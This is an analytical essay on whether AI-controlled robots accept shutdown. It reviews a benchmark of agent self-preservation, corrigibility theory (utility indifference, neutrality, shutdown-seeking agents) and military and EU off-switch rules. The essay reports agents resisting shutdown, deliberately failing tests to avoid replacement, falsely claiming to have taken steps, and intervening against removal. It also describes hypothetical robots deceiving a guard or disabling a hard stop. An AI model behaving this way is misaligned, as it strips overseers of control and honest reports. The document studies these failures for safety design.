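Palisade's tests concern a single decision, whether to allow a shutdown. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, covers nine decisions, including giving up access, handing work to a replacement and reporting one's own faults. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an AI agent to make a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent has to file a safety report about its own dose checks, which will get it deactivated. The agents act through software tools, not robot bodies, and the benchmark applies fixed rules to the record of their actions to determine whether they took the required step.

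The team ran 15 models for a total of 6,944 episodes and found self-preservation in 26.4% of them. In 70% of those cases, the outcome that the person needed never came about. The team sorted the behaviour into four forms. An agent may argue openly for staying on, delay the step, act covertly by misreporting what it knows or has done, or intervene against the mechanism that would remove it. One case can involve several forms, so the percentages in each row add up to more than 100:

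| Model | Episodes with self-preservation | Open | Delay | Covert | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 71% | 43% | 55% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61% | 95% | 97% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Among the lowest | 94% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 75% | 55% | 20% | 5% |

The first two models have nearly the same rate but would behave very differently in a robot. Gemini 3.1 Pro often acted covertly or intervened, and it blocked the outcome in nearly nine in ten of its cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly stalled, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but they accepted that deferring can be reasonable. Deferring is also what the designers want in the off-switch game, so the 61% rate probably overstates the danger from Claude Haiku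 5.5.

To find out what agents were protecting, the team compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would be harmed. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences. That looks like self-preservation for its own sake, which DeepMind's test did not find. Other pairs suggest different motives. A coding agent asked to delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves.

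Suspicion that the scenario was a test explains little of this, since telling agents they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%.

The most useful result for robot designers is that agents blocked an unwelcome step more often when they had to carry it out themselves. In twelve of the scenarios, the agent had to do so, and it blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes. When the team rewrote these scenarios so that the step would happen unless the agent interfered, agents objected more often but blocked the outcome in only about 16% of episodes. A robot that has to run its own shutdown routine is in the first situation, while one whose button starts the shutdown without its involvement is in the second. A separate stop circuit goes further by leaving the robot nothing to interfere with.

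Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, in 69% of episodes, while their resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the requests tested. A robot that stops every time its stop button is pressed might still resist losing access to a door or a camera, and would then comply with shutdown without being corrigible. Testers could easily miss this resistance if they only read what the robot writes. In 35% of the cases of self-preservation, the agent promised to take the requested step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't.

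### What robot developers measure

Developers of robot models mostly test whether the robot recognises danger to people, which is a different kind of safety from accepting shutdown. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based partly on hospital injury reports. A successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

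Gemini Robotics 2 splits the work between models. One turns camera images and instructions into movements. Another, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task, talks to people and sends instructions to the first model. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, ASIMOV-Agentic also tests how well the planner monitors its surroundings.

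Google also reported improved results on detecting people nearby. The planner halted a humanoid when someone came close and let it resume on its own once the area was clear. Resuming automatically is sensible after a stop triggered by the robot's own sensors, but it would be wrong after a person orders a stop, since the EU's rules don't let a machine restart just because someone has released the emergency stop. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind had cautioned that an earlier version of the feature was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot would still need a stop that works when the model fails to notice someone.

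The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark covers refusal, but the abilities that Google lists for it do not include accepting a person's order to stop, leaving the stop mechanism alone, or protecting the robot. *Inspect Robots* (2026) measured refusal on a real two-armed robot by giving six models four unsafe instructions, with 20 trials of each. Four of the models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped doll. Refusing such instructions is desirable, but a robot that is good at refusing orders also has to recognise that it should not refuse an order to stop.

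Robots run by language models have also been bad at simple self-protection. Andon Labs had such models run an office robot and found that it kept driving off the stairs when asked to clean. The best model in those tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed a butter-delivery task 40% of the time, against 95% for human operators, according to eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum*. Newer models are much more capable, but a model can interfere with a shutdown in software before it can reliably keep its robot from falling. A cliff reflex like the Create 3's would have helped without giving the model a new reason to resist a stop.

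### An instruction to protect the robot

None of these experiments tested a robot instructed both to protect itself and to allow shutdown, which is the combination engineers build. Palisade and DeepMind varied the instruction to allow shutdown, and DeepMind also varied what would happen to the model afterwards. *SafeRelBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot planning, comes closer, because one of its prompts includes an instruction to consider "the agent's own operational safety and risks". But the same prompt includes instructions to consider people and hazards in the surroundings, so any change in behaviour could come from those instructions instead. The benchmark measures how safely a robot carries out tasks and doesn't test whether it allows shutdown.

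Two of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons give indirect evidence. Agents told that a better successor was available had about 5 percentage points fewer blocked outcomes than agents told that nothing else came close to them, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's data halved blocked outcomes, from 24% to 12%. If robots behave similarly, what a robot would lose by being stopped may matter more than how valuable its designers say it is. An owner could then reduce resistance by making stops gentle and reversible, and by making sure the model's instructions describe them that way.

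A direct test could run Palisade's simulated robot dog patrol with and without an instruction to avoid damage, and with a stop that either sits the dog down or lets it drop. If the instruction raised the rate of interference only when the dog would drop, the cause would be the expected damage and not the shutdown itself. Detecting a rise from 52% to 67% with 80% probability would take about 170 trials of each version, which is practical in simulation but slow on a physical robot.

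## Whether a robot can guard itself and still accept shutdown

Clear instructions reduce a language model's resistance to shutdown but do not guarantee that it will comply. Some theorists have therefore tried to design an agent's preferences so that it has no motive to interfere with its off switch. With such preferences, the patrol robot would have to avoid damage and keep its radio and stop button working, while being neither for nor against a guard switching it off.

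The need to look after the radio and the button follows from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who introduced that notion to AI safety. As Thorstad lists their conditions, a corrigible agent should:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break
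- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes

The condition about repair makes some self-preservation part of corrigibility. Suppose a low branch could snap the patrol robot's aerial. If the robot did nothing to avoid damage, it would walk on, and the guard could no longer order it to stop by radio. Ducking protects both the robot and the guard's control over it. Keeping enough charge in the battery to run the radio does the same. This reasoning doesn't extend to the legs, because a robot with broken legs is still easy to stop. It also doesn't allow the robot to delay obeying an order to stop until it has fixed its aerial.

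The condition about change covers any helpers the robot creates. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) count a system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too. A patrol robot that sat down on command after sending a drone to finish its round would not count as shut down.

MIRI, the research institute where most of the team was based, announced the work in *New paper* (2014) and said that no proposal had yet met all the conditions and that the problem was "wide-open". In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) found real progress on resistance to shutdown but still no robust solution.

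### Compensating the robot for a stop

The oldest proposal is utility indifference. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it didn't care whether the explosives went off. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the general idea as two scoring rules with a switch between them. The AI should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to cause or prevent its use.

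In the usual version, one rule, *U*<sub>N</sub>, scores normal work and another, *U*<sub>S</sub>, scores shutting down properly. A compensation term, *θ*, makes up the difference:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + \theta & \text{if someone does} \end{cases}$$

$$\theta = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}]$$

The agent calculates *θ* separately for each plan. On the patrol robot's route past the office, the guard stopped 20% of rounds and the robot finished 95% of the rest. If a stopped round scores 0, the compensation is 0.95, and the route is worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.95. The route over rough ground behind the warehouse is worth only 0.90, so the robot now walks past the guard.

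As a side effect, the formula makes the robot ignore damage caused by a stop when it chooses a route. Suppose the office route includes a staircase, and a stop there makes the robot tumble, a loss of 0.5. The compensation rises to 1.45 to offset the loss, so the robot still values the route at 0.95. It will choose the stairs over a ramp on which it would finish 94% of unstopped rounds. The owner does better with the ramp, which is worth about 0.75, than with the stairs, which are worth 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66 after counting the damage.

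Designers could choose not to compensate the robot for damage. But if a stop did the same damage everywhere near the office, the office route would then be worth 0.76 + 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.85, and the robot would go back to the route behind the warehouse. Utility indifference can therefore make a robot careless about damage from stops or leave it with a reason to avoid being stopped. Both problems are smaller when stops do less damage.

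Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that a POST agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down. It therefore has no incentive to preserve its ability to respond to a shutdown command. For example, a patrol robot that is supposed to sit down on that command might let its sitting routine fall into disrepair.

Soares and colleagues called the other failure managing the news. Suppose a lorry blocks the last gate on half of all nights and stops the robot from finishing, so its round is worth 0.5 on average. The robot could set its camera in advance to send the guard an alarming picture whenever the lorry is there. If the guard always responded by stopping the robot, it would finish every round that wasn't stopped, so *E*[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press] would be 1. The compensation for being stopped would also be 1, so the robot would double its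 average score by deceiving the guard.

### Why an ordinary planner takes sides

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems. The first is that many agents will act to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed. The paper also proves that an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed will try to cause the press. An agent with no preference would do neither, but the second theorem implies that a useful agent will seldom lack a preference.

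Suppose the patrol robot can check between 0 and 5 gates in either a short patrol or a long one, and always prefers more gates to fewer in patrols of the same length. There are then 36 ways to pair a short patrol with a long one. If the robot has no preference between 3 gates in a short patrol and 4 in a long one, it must prefer 4 gates in the short patrol to 4 in the long one. Each long patrol can therefore be matched with at most one short patrol without the robot preferring either, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the guard either to press the button or not to press it.

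Thornley's third theorem shows that an agent with even a little patience will sometimes accept a worse result now in order to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later, and that a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. Designers therefore can't count on a robot leaving the button alone just because interfering takes time and energy. They also can't simply remove the patience, because it makes the agent useful.

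The second and third theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption.

### No preference between short and long lives

Under Thornley's proposal, the robot has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. If shutdown comes at 2 a.m., the robot prefers 5 gates to 3. It has no preference between 3 gates with shutdown at 2 a.m. and 5 gates with shutdown at 4 a.m. Adding a sixth gate to the longer night doesn't create a preference. If the robot had valued the two nights exactly equally, the sixth gate would have made it prefer the longer one.

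Thornley argues that a competent agent with these preferences will be neutral: it will never accept a loss merely to change the chances of an earlier or later shutdown. In a version of his paperclip example that uses gates instead, the robot can spend its first hour either checking a gate or blocking its stop button.

| | If the stop comes after one hour | If the stop comes after two hours | Average |
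|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 gate (90% likely) | 3 gates (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 gates (10% likely) | 2 gates (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary planner compares the options by their averages and blocks the shutdown button. A neutral robot compares the options separately for each stopping time. It leaves the button alone because doing so gives one more gate in both cases.

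Under some further conditions, the robot maximises its expected score while ignoring its influence on when it is shut down. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at each moment. If the chance of dying soon were small, the person would still make long-term investments but wouldn't bother trying to stay alive.

The argument works only if the robot has to give something up to resist shutdown. If the most convenient resting place happens to put its shutdown button against a wall, neutrality gives the robot no reason to move. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

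### Damage, forged orders and a neglected radio

We might expect a robot that didn't care how long it lasted to walk in front of a car. Thornley avoids this problem by defining shutdown as receiving a specific signal. A robot crushed by a car has not received the signal, so its trajectory continues, but it achieves nothing more.

In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot knows that the shutdown signal will come at the fifth step. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has a 50% chance of scoring 4, one point for each step before the signal, and a 50% chance of scoring nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it loses the first point but scores 3, so it waits. Of all the proposals, this one separates damage from shutdown most clearly, and it lets engineers keep collision avoidance in a robot that is neutral about its off switch.

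Thornley's example doesn't include a stop that itself does damage, so what follows extends his reasoning. In his notation a trajectory ends at shutdown, so a fall caused by the stop isn't counted. The patrol robot would then be as careless on stairs as it was under utility indifference. If its designers do count the fall, the robot behaves as it should. It has a reason to avoid the stairs, where a stop would do more damage whenever it happened, but no reason to avoid the guard, who affects only the chance of a stop.

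However, the robot would also score higher, no matter when it was stopped, if the guard could use only the gentle stop. That would give it a reason to disable the hard stop, which is there to protect people caught in its legs. Putting the hard stop on a separate circuit would prevent this, as would leaving the damage from hard stops out of the score.

A forged stop order raises a similar question of definition. If any well-formed signal counts as shutdown, a neutral robot will make no effort to avoid a thief who can forge one. If only a genuine signal counts, a forged stop is a kind of damage, and the robot can guard against it. But a robot that could adjust its own check on orders would then make it as strict as possible, because stricter checks reduce its losses to thieves and it is neutral about delaying genuine stops. People therefore have to set the check and keep it out of the robot's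 control.

Neutrality is least effective at getting the robot to maintain its radio. If a broken aerial affects only whether the guard can stop the robot, a neutral robot won't repair it, because it won't use resources just to change when it is shut down. Thornley acknowledges that being shutdownable, in his sense, is narrower than Soares and colleagues' corrigibility, which includes repairing the button. But his proposal allows almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, so designers could score the robot for every hour its radio and button work, regardless of when it is shut down.

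### Training for neutrality, and its cost

Thornley's proposal comes with a training method. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) used it on simulated agents that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to make the episode last longer. The reward for coins shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same episode length, so it does best by varying the length and collecting as many coins as it can each time. The team measured neutrality with the formula

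$$-\sum_l P(l)\,\log_2 P(l)$$

where *P*(*l*) is the chance that the agent chooses length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0. The trained agents came close to the maximum for neutrality, and also for the share of the available coins they collected in the time they had.

An agent that picks at random between short and long episodes might also pick at random between allowing a shutdown and resisting it. Thornley answers that a competent agent outside the laboratory treats every stopping time as possible. Allowing and resisting are then gambles over the same set of stopping times, so the agent compares them separately for each time, as in the table of gates, and allows the shutdown. The reasoning is sound if the agent has learned the preference and not just a habit of varying its episodes on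 a grid. The coin experiments don't settle whether a robot would learn the preference.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss. For the patrol robot, the loss would probably be small. A flat battery isn't a shutdown signal, so the robot would still recharge, but it wouldn't make a special effort to ask the guard for another hour of work.

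Recklessness is a more serious objection for robots. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Working brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but for any given shutdown time stealing earns $1 more, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. That may be acceptable when only money is at stake, but a robot that cut through a crowd because it ignored the likelihood of being stopped could injure someone before anyone retrained it.

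### A robot whose first goal is to be off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. Such an AI does the work if it can't reach its off switch, but if it has dangerous abilities, it uses them to reach the switch and turn itself off. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, had earlier described this as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

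Conitzer places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, reliable off switch outside it. Any worrying ability should let the AI escape the inner sandbox quickly. For example, visiting a certain public website could open it, so an AI that gained unrestricted internet access would shut down at once.

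An informal theorem gives the conditions for this approach to work. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which a system can reach the switch. Developers must test a system between the two levels before they build anything stronger. That system must press the switch immediately, and the developers must then stop. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. Developers could be tempted to restart the system with a tougher inner sandbox, which would defeat the purpose.

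An AI might also spend all its time looking for the switch. Conitzer answers that designers can make giving up after a short while the AI's best option. People might come to depend on an AI before it finds the switch, so the puzzles should be ones that a system solves either immediately or never.

A robot's body makes the proposal harder to apply. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a simple shutdown-seeking agent whose reward is zero at shutdown and negative everywhere else. If a wrecked machine counted as shut down, a patrol robot with that reward might walk off the loading dock. Conitzer anticipates this kind of problem and suggests making the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down", which would rule out walking off the dock. But the patrol robot's button is on its back, and the robot could press it by backing into a wall.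 The designers would have to move the button out of the robot's reach but keep it within everyone else's.

A robot whose main goal is to be shut down would at least have a good reason to look after its radio, since that is how a stop order arrives. It would also have a reason to alarm the guard into sending one. Soares and colleagues raised this objection, which Goldstein and Robinson consider less serious than it looks. The proposal is a poor fit for a military robot, because an enemy who offered to switch the robot off would be helping it reach its main goal.

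### Safety values in order of rank

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University returns to the engineers' idea of a ranking. Nayebi gives an agent five separate scores, in order of priority: deference to people, preserving their access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact on its surroundings, and its task. The weights differ so much that no gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where neither the human nor the agent sees everything, and extends the guarantees to many steps.

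Large enough gaps between the weights make the weighted sum behave like a ranking, as the capped danger penalty did. Suppose the patrol robot's task score, which includes a value for avoiding damage, can vary by at most 10 points, and the smallest loss of switch access that matters scores 0.1. Leaving truthfulness and impact aside, switch access then needs a weight above 100 for that loss to outweigh any gain in task score.

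If designers put survival in the task score, the robot never resists a stop to avoid being damaged by it. Its survival value could no longer lead it to bypass its guard, as it did in the off-switch game. The robot would also protect its aerial before its legs, and move away from a jammer that cut off contact with the guard. This is the only proposal that makes looking after the switch part of the robot's values.

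A strict ranking can also let trivial differences decide what the robot does. The radio signal is slightly weaker at the far gate than at the dock, and if every such difference counted, the robot would never leave the dock. Designers can avoid this by having the robot ignore signal losses below a threshold, such as a few seconds without contact. Forged orders are a harder problem, because a deferential robot that accepts one as genuine will put it above everything else, including its own defences against capture.

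*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for both incomplete preferences, as in Thornley's proposal, and ranked values, where no amount of a lower value can outweigh a higher one, as in Nayebi's. One of its conditions is that an agent's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown shouldn't depend on each other. This is hard to meet in a robot that falls when it loses power, because its owner may want it to take the stairs if nobody is going to shut it down and the ramp if somebody is.

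Nobody is known to have tried any of these designs on a physical robot. Conitzer reports no trials, Nayebi's guarantees are mathematical, and most results from the method for training neutrality come from simulated grids.

### Compliance in specified circumstances

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets weaker requirements, leaving out the conditions about deception and repair. The agent should shut down on request in certain circumstances, should not try to prevent requests in those circumstances, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad is mainly concerned with circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

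A drone needs some allowance for circumstances because it can't safely cut its motors in flight. But if *C* covers only drones on the ground, nobody can shut down a drone in the air. A better rule is that the drone must always comply, but how it complies depends on its circumstances. In the air, it would land within a time limit and then switch off, and the operator would keep a harder stop for emergencies.

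Leaving a robot under fire out of *C* would be more dangerous, because a robot speeding towards a wall as shells land would be free to ignore an operator who had seen children in its path. The exception would also require a judgement about whether the robot is under fire. If the robot makes that judgement, a planner that scores higher by carrying on has an incentive to classify an ambiguous noise as a shell.

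Thorstad's version suits robots better in one respect. Thornley requires that an agent not try to get its shutdown button pressed. Thorstad drops this requirement because an agent may be right to encourage its own shutdown when carrying on would do harm. If the patrol robot notices that a leg joint is failing near a group of visitors, it should tell the guard and ask to be switched off. The robot must report the fault truthfully, however, because it could otherwise use the same request to get out of a round it was unlikely to finish.

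## What military policy and law require of an off switch

Thorstad would have designers specify when an agent must accept shutdown. Military policies and product-safety laws set similar requirements, but they put the duty on the people who build and use a machine. These rules differ on who must be able to stop the machine, when, and what should happen if it loses contact with its operator.

### The Pentagon's rules for weapons

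In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. The fifth, "governable", commits the department to "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The wording leaves open who should have this ability. The principle fits instrumental self-preservation well, because nobody intends it, but fits engineered self-preservation less well. If designers deliberately let a robot reach cover before it obeys an order to stop, the delay is intended behaviour, even if it proves dangerous.

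The Department of Defense's current policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), incorporates the principle and adds firmer rules. A weapon's controls must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions, whether or not the weapon is misbehaving. But deactivating a function doesn't necessarily shut down the whole machine, so an operator might be able to turn off a robot's targeting while the robot keeps driving.

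The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Ending an engagement is closer to an abort than to a shutdown, because a drone that breaks off an attack can still fly home.

Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Whether this is possible depends on how quickly the operator can react compared with how quickly the weapon attacks. If a weapon can attack a new target every 2 seconds and its operator needs 10 seconds to notice a mistake and react, the weapon could attack about five targets before the operator stops it.

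The directive allows autonomous weapons that lack this kind of supervision, but most of them need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases. The Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review.

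The directive does not cover unarmed machines. This excludes reconnaissance drones like the RQ-170, whose owners may care a great deal about not losing them, and would exclude a military version of the patrol robot. The 2021 precepts guide does cover unarmed machines, but it is only advisory.

In one respect the 2023 version requires less than its predecessor. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, explained the change in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). Under the old rules, a supervised weapon defending a base could skip the senior review only if people were with it, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new rules also exempt weapons that defend a base from elsewhere over a network, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Someone standing beside a weapon can turn it off even when an enemy is jamming its radio links, so the old condition provided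 a way to stop the weapon that the new rules don't guarantee.

American forces may keep more control than the directive requires. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. A military could drop that practice without changing the drone.

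### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's latest plans for autonomous systems on 2 December without mentioning an update. The defense secretary must tell Congress's defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, but the notice need not be public, so the department could have made a change that outsiders haven't seen. For now, the 2023 text is the only public guide to what the directive requires on deactivation.

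The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It does not explicitly require an off switch. Deactivation could count as corrective action, but so could a software update made days later.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A few months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Taken literally, the rule prevents a manufacturer from keeping a remote off switch for a military robot, even to deal with a dangerous fault that only the manufacturer has noticed.

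It also discourages designers from making a robot stop when it loses contact, since a jammer could then disable it. European law requires some civilian machines to stop when they lose contact, so a company selling the same robot to military and civilian buyers might have to give it opposite settings.

### A means of intervention in the Senate bill

In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Their bill would settle the question that the 2020 principle left open by requiring human operators to "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour. The addition of "illegal" covers cases where a weapon attacks a protected target as its designers intended.

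The bill's exceptions are broad. They cover unarmed platforms, as the directive's do, and operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The directive exempts these weapons only from the senior review, while the bill as introduced also exempts them from the requirement for a means of deactivation. This may make little practical difference if "operator-supervised" keeps its present meaning, since an operator could still end the weapon's engagements. But it would be strange for the law not to require an off switch for weapons whose job is to keep a robot intact.

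Another exception could cover weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defense secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify Congress's defense committees. Any of these committees could block the exception by objecting within 30 days.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text requires a method of intervention or termination, and a fail-safe mechanism that allows manual control. Unlike PX4's failsafes, which take control from a person, this mechanism would give it back. The text would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could show how often stop commands fail.

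These provisions were not law in the summer of 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, and Liang thought its path through Congress was uncertain. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updated the directive, but would let it decide more of the details.

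### Civilian robots in Europe

The EU's Machinery Regulation, mandatory from January 2027, is stricter about stopping. Besides the emergency stop, it requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function where relevant. The supervisor must receive enough information to notice danger, and must be able to stop the machine remotely or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. A civilian patrol robot that lost its link behind a steel warehouse would presumably have to stop there, unless its supervisor had another way to reach it.

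Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems can include AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The act does not define a safe state, so makers of humanoid robots could still choose whether a stopped robot sits or stands.

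The act originally gave makers of AI for regulated products such as machinery until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending that deadline by up to a year. The act doesn't apply to AI made exclusively for military use, so a robot could need an Article 14 stop at a warehouse but not at an army depot.

### Stop orders that an enemy can block

Military planners object that an enemy may jam a stop channel or use it to send forged orders. CSIS calls the link to a human operator a "tether" and wants machines that can keep operating without it.

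These are good reasons not to make every military robot halt when its radio goes silent. They are weaker reasons for leaving out a stop command, because a robot can accept authenticated orders while it has a link and follow preset limits when it doesn't. The rules differ in what they require at that point:

| Rule | What must happen after contact is lost |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 version | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets by itself |
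| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | A weapon must end an engagement that it can't complete within its limits, since it can't ask its operator |
| Senate bill as introduced | The same, apart from the exceptions |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A remote-controlled machine must stop, and an autonomous mobile machine must not operate without its supervisory function |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing specific |

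The first row comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence, although it does require designers to allow for failures caused by jamming and poor communications. The omission may make little practical difference, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as having an autonomous mode, which normally requires the senior review.

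Limits on time and area are useful because they are stored on the weapon and still apply when it loses contact with its operator. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to search 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes, and an enemy jams its link after 20. The drone may continue attacking for 10 more minutes, when nobody can call it back, and then has to stop. Jamming gains the enemy less than it would against a drone that stopped at once, and the commander knows in advance how long the drone might be out of control. A shorter limit would reduce that time but end more missions early. The limits still depend on the drone's clock and navigation working, and an enemy may be able to feed it a false position.

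International law already requires some mines to disable themselves without an outside signal. Under the 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention since 2014 but had not agreed on a binding instrument by July 2026. Much of their disagreement is over how much control people should have. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. That phrase leaves open whether a weapon needs an off switch. One government could argue that choosing the target, time and area beforehand is enough control, while another could insist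 on being able to recall the weapon until impact. The talks proceed by consensus, so any state can block a recall requirement.

### Stops at more than one place

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that lawmakers have relied too much on the image of a single red button. A capable AI system may work around an attempt to stop it, and halting it in one place may leave it running in another. If software in a data centre directs a fleet of patrol robots, pressing the button on one robot doesn't prevent the software from sending another. Shutting down the software instead might leave the first robot walking under the control of its own onboard computer.

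Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop a system at every site where someone could halt it. Public authorities would also have emergency power to order interruptions to infrastructure such as data centres. These measures are the legal counterpart of a separate stop circuit because they work without the system's cooperation. Perez also wants fallbacks that work without AI in case the stop fails.

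Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents to find out how often people stop harmful AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop would have been possible, those involving physical harm mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while those involving economic or informational harm mostly lacked the legal authority to do so. These figures are rough because judging whether someone could have stopped an event involves guesswork. But they suggest that for robots, a law giving someone the right to order a stop would achieve little unless it also required manufacturers to build a working stop mechanism.

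Few laws currently require a way to stop an AI system. In a survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, Perez found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate an interruption or when a system may start again.

People may also fail to use a stop that works. In February 2026 a man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. More buttons wouldn't have helped unless someone had recognised the danger and felt responsible for acting.

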